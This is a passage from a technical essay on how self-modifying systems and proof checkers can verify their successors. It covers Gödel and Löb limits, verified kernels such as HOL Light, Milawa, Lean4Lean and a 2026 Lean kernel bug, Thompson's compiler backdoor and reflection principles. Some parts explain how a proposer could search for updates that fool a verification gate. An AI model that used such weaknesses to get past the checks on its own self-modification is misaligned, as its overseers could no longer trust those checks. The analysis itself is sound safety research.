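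*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken this requirement. If the last three steps are only approximately right, the advantage of rewriting is at most the sum of their errors. The document argues that these errors shrink to zero on average for an agent that learns from experience, if the agent meets certain conditions on how well it learns. The error terms are the agent's own probabilities, so it can act on them without forming beliefs about its beliefs. But an agent's low estimate of its own error is reassuring only if its estimates are good, which depends on the learning conditions. The main version of the result also keeps an outside assumption, that the agent's choices in the two situations are statistically independent.

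An average error that tends to zero is a weak guarantee for self-modification. An agent could misjudge the value of a rewrite in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, making infinitely many mistakes, and still meet it. One bad rewrite may be enough to remove the rule that the theorem is about. Even the exact theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it. The proof also works for any utility function, so an agent with a harmful goal would have just as little reason to change.

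## Proof assistants that verify themselves

The guarantee of lean-emerald depends on Lean's kernel, which is software and can have bugs. Since people use proof assistants to prove software correct, an obvious idea is to use one to verify a kernel, perhaps even its own. Harrison (2006) put the problem as "Who checks the checker?" in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

### Faithful code and a sound logic

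Verifying a proof checker takes two proofs, one about its code and one about its logic:

- If the program accepts a sentence S, then S follows by the rules of the logic.
- If S follows by the rules of the logic, then S is true.

The first claim compares a program with a list of rules. It concerns only what the program does with finite strings of symbols, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. The second claim is a reflection principle, so no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove it about itself. If a consistent logic proves that its own kernel accepts every correct proof, it also can't prove that the kernel never accepts 0 = 1.

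Both kinds of error have occurred in HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic. Harrison reports that early versions let users define a constant in terms of a type that didn't appear in the constant itself. For example, a user could define c as "the type α has exactly one element". Then c is true if α is a one-element type and false if α is a two-element type. The logic was therefore inconsistent, even if the code implemented it correctly.

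In other cases the rules were fine but the code mixed up variables. HOL treats an x of type α and an x of boolean type as two different variables. A function that takes the boolean x and returns the other x is constant. If the code replaces α with the boolean type without renaming either x, the two variables merge, and the constant function becomes one that returns its argument.

### HOL Light

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, and no other part of the system may create a theorem. Harrison rewrote the core of this code by hand as definitions inside HOL Light, leaving out the mechanisms for adding new constants and types. He then proved the rules sound. Because HOL can't prove its own consistency, he proved two neighbouring results:

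- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.

HOL starts from a type of booleans and a type of individuals, and forms function types from them. Without the axiom of infinity, a single individual is enough, so every type can be a finite set. Full HOL provides an infinite set that contains all of these finite sets. With the axiom, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers, so the function types require the set of all subsets of the natural numbers, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold them all.

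Axiom I asserts that there is a set X that is larger than the set of natural numbers and, for every set smaller than X, larger than the set of all its subsets. The standard set theory ZF proves that such a set exists, so most mathematicians already accept this extra assumption.

The first result covers the bugs Harrison was worried about, even though it applies to HOL without the axiom of infinity and people use HOL with it. He says that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and that they led to contradictions with or without the axiom.

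A bug in HOL Light could also have let a faulty proof of these results through. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in just this proof. He adds that Isabelle, another proof assistant, can recheck HOL Light's proofs. Rechecking is the better answer because it doesn't depend on HOL Light's code.

### Milawa and Candle

Jared Davis's Milawa comes closest to a self-modifying system because it replaces its own proof checker. According to Kookamara's *Milawa*, the first checker, A, is short enough for people to verify by reading it. A then checks a proof that a more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A would accept. B does the same for C, and so on up to the last checker, a full theorem prover with automatic search.

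Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because its kernel can switch from proof checker A to a successor B without a proof that everything B accepts is true. It needs only a proof, checked by A, that A's rules can prove every statement S that B accepts. A's logic can't in general get from "A's rules prove S" to S without a reflection principle, but the kernel doesn't need that step to switch to B. Weaver's machine similarly acts on a sentence that it has only proved assertible.

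The chain can therefore continue for any number of generations without needing a weaker theory at each step. But no checker in the chain can prove a formula that A's rules don't already prove. Later checkers are more convenient and accept much shorter proofs, and they are exactly as sound as A.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Myreen and Davis) uses a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows that logic. It combines this with an earlier proof about a Lisp system for x86 processors, including its compiler and memory management, so the final theorem covers the machine code. This adds the assumption that HOL, a stronger logic than Milawa's, is sound, so the theorem gives no assurance to someone who doubts HOL.

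Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues published in 2022, does something similar for HOL Light. It reimplements HOL Light in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. Because HOL Light's logic is as strong as HOL4's, the soundness proof needs an extra assumption that some type in HOL4 can serve as a universe of sets, with an infinite set and the usual operations. The proof also covers the definitions of constants and types that Harrison left out.

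### Rocq and the assumption that computation ends

Rocq, formerly called Coq, is a proof assistant based on type theory, in which a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type. Checking a proof can involve running parts of it. For instance, a list of length 2 + 2 has the same type as a list of length 4, which the checker confirms by computing 2 + 2. If such a computation never ended, the checker might never finish.

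MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to verify a checker for Rocq in Rocq. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes its parts, including a formal specification of Rocq's type theory and a checker that is correct (it accepts only well-typed terms) and complete (it accepts all of them). According to *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (2025), the proof that MetaRocq's calculations end assumes that every well-typed term is strongly normalising, meaning that no sequence of calculation steps starting from the term goes on forever.

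Rocq can't prove this assumption about its own full logic, because the assumption implies that the logic is consistent. Suppose there were a proof of the false proposition that used no extra axioms. If that proof is strongly normalising, it can be reduced until no step remains. The result would have to start with one of the basic forms for building a proof of falsehood, but there are none. This argument is elementary enough to carry out in Rocq.

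MetaRocq has also relied on the correctness of Rocq's guard checker, which tests whether a recursive function calls itself only on smaller arguments. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that the project, then called MetaCoq, took this correctness as an axiom, although the guard checker had caused soundness bugs in the past. Gödel's theorem does not require this code to go unverified, so future work could remove at least part of the assumption.

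The verification has been useful anyway. The MetaRocq team found a bug in Rocq while working on the seemingly obvious theorem that one can drop unused variables from a context.

### Lean4Lean and the bugs of 2026

Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a term showing that Lean's calculations don't always end, so MetaRocq's assumption would be false for Lean. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent. A proof on paper interprets Lean's types as sets and shows that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sizes. That proof doesn't cover Lean's more recent features, and *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, January 2026) still described the soundness proof as unformalised.

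Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean by Mario Carneiro. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. Like lean-grey's evaluator, it runs on limited fuel, which Carneiro sets at 1,000 nested calls, enough for Mathlib. Because of this limit, he only has to prove that any type the checker returns is correct, not that the checker always finds an answer. This requires no assumption about whether calculations end.

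The published version, Carneiro (2026), verifies only some representative functions and leaves several basic properties of Lean's type theory as conjectures. One is that each expression has only one type, if types that calculation shows to be equal count as the same. Carneiro had proved this on paper in earlier work but later found an error in the proof. He says the largest remaining theoretical gap is the missing theory of inductive types, which are Lean's general method for defining data types. The work uncovered a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, which has since been fixed.

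A bug in this gap became known in July 2026. It concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. If a definition had an unused type parameter, the kernel could skip the type check on an expression placed there. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use this to make the kernel accept any theorem, even with comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking dishonest proofs.

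The demonstration was a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the proof. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the proof also used an unrelated one in an older version of Nanoda, as *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains. The proof placed the bad expression where Lean's kernel never checked it and the old Nanoda accepted it. The postmortem also lists Lean4Lean as affected.

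In 2006 Harrison described a "robust view" that bugs in theorem provers do happen but rarely produce apparent proofs of real results. That is plausible when people are trying to write correct proofs and run into a bug by accident. But the Collatz proof came from a deliberate search, and AI has made such searches easier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits a researcher working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering another kernel bug six days earlier. A gate for a self-modifying system has to withstand this kind of search, because the system's proposer looks for anything the gate will accept.

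### Inner and outer HOL

The other projects verify a proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wanted to verify a system that uses a proof checker to choose its own replacement. Their example is an operating system that can install a new version of itself but must never overwrite a certain file.

A simple gate would require a proof that the new version protects the file until the next replacement, and check that the new version's gate has identical code. Verifying this system takes one proof that the checker is faithful and one use of reflection. Verification is harder if an update may also change the gate. The first version then has to rely on the second version's gate to check a third, so reflection must work repeatedly.

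Fallenstein and Kumar work in HOL4 and distinguish two copies of its logic. They prove theorems in outer HOL. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic as data. For example, the expression x + 1 stands for a number in outer HOL, while its inner counterpart is a data structure containing the names of the successor function and the variable x. For an outer sentence φ, let ⌜φ⌝ be its inner counterpart.

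Earlier work had proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. A model assigns a meaning to each inner name, using objects from a universe of sets, which outer HOL represents by a type called μ. Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜version 1 never overwrites the file⌝. The soundness theorem then implies only that this data structure has the value "true" in every model. To learn anything about the real version 1, we need a model that gives the inner names the same meanings as the outer ones.

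Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds such a model for each sentence. It goes through the user's definitions in order and makes each inner name stand for a copy, inside μ, of the corresponding outer object. It then proves, from the smallest parts of the sentence upwards, that the inner meaning is always the copy of the outer meaning. Reflection now takes four steps:

1. Inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.
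2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model.
3. So ⌜φ⌝ is true in the matching model.
4. In that model, ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly if φ is true, so φ.

Outer HOL can't prove that the model in step 3 exists, because the existence of any model of HOL implies that HOL is consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that μ is larger than the type of individuals and has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This means three things:

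- μ is uncountable, so it is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than μ, so is the set of its subsets.
- If one combines fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, the result is still smaller than μ.

The first two conditions are essentially Harrison's axiom I, and adding the third makes them much stronger. The first two hold for the union of the natural numbers, the set of their subsets, the set of subsets of that, and so on. The third fails because this union combines only countably many smaller sets. ZFC proves that the union exists, but if ZFC is consistent, it doesn't prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

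Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that they assume more than a model of HOL requires, because they wanted an assumption that set theorists had already studied closely. Bauer (2011), in *Inconsistency of Inaccessibility*, observes that people routinely use the type universes of proof assistants such as Coq, which are the counterpart of inaccessible cardinals. Long use without a contradiction is evidence for the assumption, though it isn't a proof.

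### Why the assumption can't be used again inside

The inner proof of ⌜φ⌝ may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL. A second version of the operating system that uses inner HOL therefore can't assume an inaccessible cardinal, so it can't use the same argument to show that a third version is trustworthy.

Writing the assumption into the sentence, so that φ becomes "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", doesn't succeed in passing it along, because the matching model has to contain a copy of every type that φ mentions. A model built from μ can't contain a copy of μ, so the program would require μ to be smaller than μ.

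Using another type ν in the sentence avoids the contradiction. The inner proof may then assume that ν is strongly inaccessible, but the outer argument must assume this too, along with a larger inaccessible μ to hold the model. However often this step is repeated, the outer argument needs one more inaccessible cardinal than the inner proof, as Gödel's theorem requires. With a fixed supply of cardinals, each version could trust only versions with fewer, and the chain would end as it did for agents with weaker and weaker theories.

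### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this by leaving the number of cardinals unspecified. L(0) means that μ is at least as large as the type of individuals. L(t + 1) means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies L(t). For example, L(3) requires three inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with all later versions it permits, protects the file through t updates. The gate installs v only if it has an inner proof of this sentence:

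For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program then proves a reflection principle in outer HOL: if inner HOL proves the gate's sentence for v, then L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the inner sentence, for the reason just given.

The designers can now prove the gate's own sentence for the first version, v₀:

1. For t = 0, they verify that v₀ itself protects the file. This is ordinary program verification.
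2. For t + 1, suppose L(t + 1) holds and v₀ installs some version v.
3. The gate must have had an inner proof of "for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)".
4. By the reflection principle and L(t + 1), Safe(t, v) holds.
5. So every version that v₀ can install is safe for t updates, and v₀ is safe for t + 1.

Reflection uses up one cardinal, but the update also uses up one of the t + 1 updates, so both numbers fall by one. Because the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to v₀, the same proof works for any v₁ with the same gate, and v₀ can accept that v₁. Every version after v₀ has to satisfy the same sentence, and none reasons in a weaker logic than its predecessor. The number t plays the same role here as the unspecified number κ in Fallenstein's self-approving agents.

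An update may also change the gate, provided somebody proves the sentence for the changed version. This is more permissive than Milawa's rule, which requires a new checker to accept only what the old one could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could allow a new checker to prove more, as long as what it proves is true.

Concluding that v₀ is safe for any number of updates still requires assuming L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this assumption holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. A weaker assumption is also enough. L(t) needs only t inaccessible cardinals, so an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many smaller inaccessible cardinals satisfies L(t) for every t.

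No version of the system can prove this assumption, and the gate depends on it. If HOL could refute L(5), the gate's sentence would require safety for at most four updates, because "if L(5), then Safe(5, v)" would be true for every v. A version that protected the file through four updates and permitted its destruction on the fifth could then pass. Refuting L(5) would require a contradiction in the theory of five inaccessible cardinals, and set theorists have never found one.

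The paper provides the reflection tool and shows how to apply it to self-replacement, but leaves building and verifying a system that replaces itself to future work. The tool doesn't support new axioms, so an update could add definitions but couldn't declare a sentence true without proving it.

### The compiler and the processor

A proof about source code does not show that the running program matches the source. Harrison notes a weakness of this kind in HOL Light. OCaml then allowed programs to change a string after creating it, so code outside the kernel could in principle alter a name inside a finished theorem. Lean had a related fault in a low-level function for cutting strings, also outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of this fault.

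Ken Thompson described a more troubling possibility in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and most compilers are themselves the output of an earlier compiler. Thompson's attack uses this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes.
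3. The attacker translates this compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code.

The source code is now clean, but the compiler binary puts both changes into every new compiler it builds from that source. Neither reading the source nor proving it correct reveals the attack. The same method would work against a proof checker. The compiler could recognise the kernel's source and add code that accepts one particular false theorem.

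David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is a partial check. It uses a suspect compiler A, A's source code S, and a compiler B from another supplier.

1. Translate S with B. The result, B₁, should behave as S prescribes, although its machine code will look different from A's because B translates in its own way.
2. Translate S again, this time with B₁, to get B₂.
3. Translate S with A, and compare the result with B₂ bit by bit.

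If neither A nor B₁ contains hidden changes, both follow the instructions in S, so they should turn the same source into identical machine code. If the results match, A has translated S faithfully, unless B inserted the same hidden changes. If they differ, the cause may be an attack, an ordinary bug, or a compiler that includes the current time in its output.

B can contain bugs or even other hidden changes, as long as it translates S correctly. Wheeler's method therefore replaces trust in A with a more limited trust in B. It checks only that the machine code matches S, so if S itself contains a mistake or an open backdoor, the two results will still match. An attacker who can corrupt both compilers can also defeat the comparison, just as the false Collatz proof got past two checkers with different bugs.

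The CakeML project runs its compiler inside HOL4's logic, which produces a theorem that the compiler's machine code correctly implements its source. An ordinary compiler still produced the copy of HOL4 that checked this theorem. The theorem also covers only a mathematical model of a processor. A physical chip can differ from the model because of a design fault, a manufacturing defect or a stray particle that flips a bit, and only tests on the hardware can reveal such differences.

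## Theories that prove their own consistency, and what they give up

The policy prove-T, the self-approving agents and HOL all met the limit set by Gödel's theorem, that a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T). Several published results that seem to contradict this either use a theory that fails one of the theorem's conditions or establish something other than Con(T). Such a result helps a self-modifying system only if what it establishes is enough for the system's gate.

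"Provable" can always be redefined so that T proves the resulting consistency sentence. Grobner (2026) gives a crude example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. Call a sentence provable* if T proves it and it is not the sentence 0 = 1. T easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*, and would do so even if T were inconsistent. The other results make less trivial changes.

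### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic. Willard built them on subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. They can still express that z is the product of x and y, and they prove every true instance, such as 3 · 4 = 12. But they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product, a property called the totality of multiplication.

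Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one line, because he adds it as an axiom: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, since it would meet Gödel's conditions and prove its own consistency. Willard showed that his weaker theories remain consistent with the axiom added. That argument, which he gave from outside the theories using stronger arithmetic, is the real evidence for their consistency.

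Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Doubling 2 30 times gives a number with 32 binary digits, while squaring it 30 times gives one with more than a billion. Gödel's argument requires T to reason about the code number of a proof and the code number of a longer proof that checks it. Roughly speaking, a theory without total multiplication can't prove that the larger code numbers exist.

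Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, confirms that theories can prove their own consistency only within narrow limits. If they include the axiom that integer multiplication is total, they can no longer prove their own consistency without becoming inconsistent. They can, however, include a version of the floating-point multiplication that computers use. This operation rounds its results, so repeated squaring doesn't keep doubling the number of significant digits.

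These theories also prove a weaker kind of consistency than the usual one. It covers only proofs by semantic tableaux, which refute the negation of a sentence by breaking it into parts, without using lemmas. Any ordinary proof can be converted into one without lemmas, but according to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the conversion may lengthen it by more than any fixed stack of exponentials. A theory that can't prove such large numbers exist may therefore rule out a tableau proof of 0 = 1 and leave open whether an ordinary one exists. Willard's theories must also give up proving that any two numbers have a sum if they are to rule out ordinary proofs too. Willard was careful about these limits, and two of his papers listed in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) have the phrase "partial respects" in their titles.

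A gate that used one of Willard's theories could prove that theory's consistency, but the proof would only restate what the gate's designer put in. The gate also couldn't prove some theorems that ordinary programs need. With lean-grey's modification multn, for example, it could confirm that (2 3 4) gives 24 but couldn't prove that applying one number to others always gives a result.

### Consistency up to a given length

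No computer can read a proof longer than its memory allows, so for a real gate it may be enough to know that T has no *short* proof of a contradiction. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence that no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer. If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, since a proof can list all the candidates and check each one. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with n (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*).

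In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of these sentences. Pavel Pudlák showed that for a wide class of theories it does, with lengths bounded by a polynomial in n. The short proof in PA treats all the candidates together. For each level of complexity, PA has a formula that defines truth up to that level, although Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula for all levels. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so one of these truth formulas covers every line. PA can then prove by induction that every line of every such proof is true, so none of them can end in the false statement 0 = 1.

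Friedman also proved a lower bound. For some ε > 0, every proof of Con_T(n) has at least about n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D(n) that expresses "no T-proof of D(n) has n symbols or fewer".
2. If T had such a short proof, T could check it and so refute D(n). T would then have a contradiction with at most p(n) symbols, where p is a fixed polynomial.
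3. T can prove step 2 briefly. So a proof of Con_T(p(n)) needs only a few more symbols to become a proof of D(n).
4. If T is consistent, it has no proof of D(n) with n symbols or fewer, by step 2. So every proof of Con_T(p(n)) has roughly n symbols or more.

If p(n) is n³, for instance, a proof that rules out contradictions of up to N symbols must have at least about N^(1/3) symbols. Pudlák improved the bound to a constant times N/(log N)² for a proof system with one extra rule, which lets a proof name an object with a given property once it has shown that such an object exists. In such a system, the length of the proof must grow nearly as fast as the length of the contradictions it rules out.

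Bounded consistency gives a gate a limited safety guarantee. Suppose the ten-routine program accepts a routine only if T proves, in at most n symbols, that the routine never overwrites a file. If an accepted routine does overwrite a file, T can refute that claim by tracing the run. If the refutation has k symbols, T has a contradiction of about n + k symbols. So if T has no contradiction of up to N symbols, no accepted routine can overwrite a file in any run whose refutation takes fewer than about N − n symbols. For any N that the designer picks, T can prove that it has no contradiction of up to N symbols.

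The guarantee does not cover longer runs. Extending it requires a longer certificate, the same difficulty that limited the programs with bounded proofs in the chocolate example. The certificate also gives no reason to trust T to someone who doubts it. If T had a contradiction a million symbols long, T could use it to prove Con_T(N) for N equal to a billion, in little more than a million symbols.

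Someone who doubts a theory's consistency might accept a proof, in a weaker theory S, that the theory has no contradiction of length n or less. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains why this would probably achieve little. Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of the shortest such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. An S-proof would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself, and the doubter could reasonably keep looking for longer ones. Pudlák adds that this conjecture must be extremely hard to prove, because it would imply that P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in computer science.

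He similarly conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. If so, in a tower of increasingly strong theories, proving at one level that the next is free of contradictions even up to a limited length could require very long proofs.

### A separate proof for each derivation

Sergei Artemov keeps the ordinary meaning of "proof" and sets no limit on length. He changes what counts as proving consistency. Con(PA) is one sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an endless list, the consistency scheme:

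- 0 does not code a PA-derivation of 0 = 1.
- 1 does not code a PA-derivation of 0 = 1.
- 2 does not code a PA-derivation of 0 = 1, and so on.

If PA is consistent, it proves each line by a calculation. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, asks for more than that, namely a selector proof. This consists of a program s, the selector, which turns any number n into a PA-proof of line n, together with a single PA-proof that s succeeds for every n. His selector works as follows:

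1. Given a derivation D, find a level of complexity that covers every formula in D.
2. Take the truth formula for that level.
3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true according to this formula.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to it, and conclude that D does not derive 0 = 1.

These steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they always work. PA therefore proves "for every D, PA has a proof that D does not derive 0 = 1", but not "for every D, D does not derive 0 = 1", which is Con(PA). The selector needs a different truth formula for each level of complexity, and no formula of PA covers all levels.

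Artemov gives several reasons for counting this as a proof of consistency. David Hilbert described a consistency proof as an operation on derivations together with a proof that the operation always succeeds, which is the form of a selector proof. Mathematicians also accept selector proofs elsewhere. They say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. PA has a recipe that produces a proof of this for each formula, but no single sentence of PA states it for all properties.

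Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Con(PA) is the wrong formula for expressing PA's consistency. Adding the whole consistency scheme to PA produces no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) does. In some models of PA, Con(PA) is false because an infinitely large "number" satisfies the formula for coding a contradiction but codes no derivation anyone could write down. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that PA can verify its own consistency and that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves.

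### What a selector proof adds

In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) takes no side on what "consistency" should mean, but his results support the main objection. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent", a result Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović. When W is PA itself, the condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is a tautology.

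Both directions of the equivalence have short proofs. Suppose PA proves, for each number x, that x does not code a contradiction in W. If PA is consistent, these sentences are all true, because PA would refute a false one by calculation. So W is consistent. Conversely, suppose W is consistent if PA is, and take any x. If x does not code a contradiction in W, PA proves this by calculation. If x does, then W is inconsistent, so PA is too, and PA proves every sentence, including that x does not code one.

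The second half also describes a trivial selector, which checks whether x codes a contradiction and, if so, uses the contradiction to "prove" that x doesn't. Grobner shows, without assuming that the theory is consistent, that every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has such a selector. Artemov calls the output for such an x a fake proof. He accepts a selector only if it comes from a genuine argument that the derivation can't end in 0 = 1. He adds that Gödel's side also needs human judgement, for example to reject Rosser's predicate as an expression of provability.

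That is a fair reply in a debate about Hilbert's programme, but it is less helpful for a machine, because a program that checks only the formal definition would accept the trivial selector too. Artemov's own selector doesn't separate sound theories from unsound ones either, since it works for every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA. Even PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" has a selector proof of its consistency. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

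A selector produces a separate assurance for each proof the system receives, which T could already do. It doesn't supply the general certificate that prove-T lacks. To reach the general statement, T would have to infer that all the assurances are true from the fact that it proves each one. Weaver showed that a consistent theory can't always make this inference, using the consistency scheme as his counterexample.

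Selector proofs are more informative when W differs from PA. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so a system that reasons in PA can't use this method to approve a successor that reasons in PA + Con(PA). But it can approve some smaller extensions. Freund and Pakhomov used selectors to show that if PA is consistent, it stays consistent when certain "slow" consistency statements, which are weaker than Con(PA), are added.

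A gate that accepted new axioms whenever PA had a selector proof of the resulting theory's consistency would still be unsafe. PA can prove Gödel's second theorem, so it proves that if PA is consistent, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent. By Gadsby's equivalence, PA then has a selector proof of the extended theory's consistency. The gate would accept the false axiom, and a later prove-T policy based on the new theory could approve a change that makes addition run forever.

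### Rules that a prover can add to itself

Artemov studied self-extending systems much earlier, in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (1999). He considered a theorem prover V that can add new rules of inference to itself after verifying them. The additions should be stable, meaning that the enlarged prover proves nothing V couldn't.

Suppose V counts the rule "from A, infer B" as verified once V proves □A → □B. If V proves □S for some sentence S, it also proves □(0 = 0) → □S, so the rule "from 0 = 0, infer S" counts as verified. Adding this rule makes S a theorem. So V is stable only if it already proves S whenever it proves □S. Artemov calls the step from □S to S the implicit reflection rule and concludes that an extendable prover of this kind needs it. If PA is consistent, the rule fails for PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which proves □⊥ but not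 ⊥.

V can't verify the implicit rule. To do so, it would have to prove □□S → □S for every S, including □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove □⊥, the statement that V is inconsistent, and a sound V can't prove that. Adding the missing principle produces a stronger prover with the same problem. Artemov calculates that a theory able to justify the whole tower of provers built by repeating this step would contain every true Π₁ sentence, and no program can list the axioms of such a theory.

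His alternative requires more evidence for each rule. Whoever proposes "from A, infer B" must supply a program f and a proof in V that f turns every proof of A into a proof of B. V can then prove that the new rule adds no theorems, because replacing each use of the rule with the proof that f constructs turns any proof in the enlarged system into a proof of the same sentence in V. The rule adds no theorems even if V is inconsistent, since V then already proves everything.

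Explicit reflection lets a self-modifying system check one assumption it needs by its own means, namely that the new version proves nothing the old one couldn't. The limitation is the same as in Milawa, where later checkers accept shorter proofs but no new theorems. Explicit reflection also doesn't make V any sounder, so a prover that starts with a false axiom can keep adding verified rules and still have every false theorem it had before.

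### Probabilities about probabilities

Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth exactly. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, ask whether a system could instead have nearly exact knowledge of its own probabilities. They consider a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain a symbol ℙ for P itself. Their reflection scheme applies to every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b:

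If a < P(S) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to "a < ℙ(S) < b".

If P(S) is 0.7, P assigns probability 1 to ℙ(S) lying between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to it lying between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but the scheme never makes P assign probability 1 to ℙ(S) being exactly 0.7.

This small gap lets the scheme avoid the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "ℙ(L) < 1/2". If P(L) were below 1/2, the scheme would make P assign probability 1 to "ℙ(L) < 1/2", so P(L) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(L) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would be 0, also a contradiction. So P(L) must be exactly 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to ℙ(L) being within any given distance of 1/2, and probability 1/2 to ℙ(L) being slightly below 1/2.

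The gap allows mistakes. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "ℙ(M) < 1". If P(M) were below 1, the scheme would make P certain of M, so P(M) must be 1. M is then false, even though P assigns it probability 1. P's error about its own probability for M is smaller than any positive number, so a gate could allow for it with a margin, for instance by requiring a probability above 99% and relying on only 98%.

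Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that such a P exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate P. If P assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves, no program can calculate it, for the same reason that no program is logically omniscient. The result shows that approximate self-knowledge is free of contradiction, but it doesn't give a computer a way to check anything.

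### Trust in later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. The probabilities can be treated as prices, where a share in a sentence S pays $1 if S is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to calculate each day's trades grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

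The self-trust theorem for logical inductors compares an inductor's probabilities on day n with its probabilities on a later day f(n). It covers any list of sentences S₁, S₂, … that an efficient program can generate, and uses a threshold such as 90%. The theorem states, roughly, that if the later probability of Sₙ is above 90%, the inductor already assigns Sₙ a probability of at least about 90% on day n, even without knowing what the later probability will be.

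The exact statement uses a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would bring back sentences like L. The weight w is 0 if the later probability of Sₙ is at most 90%, rises linearly between 90% and 91%, and is 1 above that. On day n, the inductor's expected value for "w if Sₙ is true, otherwise 0" is at least 0.9 times its expected value for w, minus an error that tends to zero as n grows. If the expected value of w is 0.5, the expected value of "w if Sₙ is true, otherwise 0" must be at least about 0.45.

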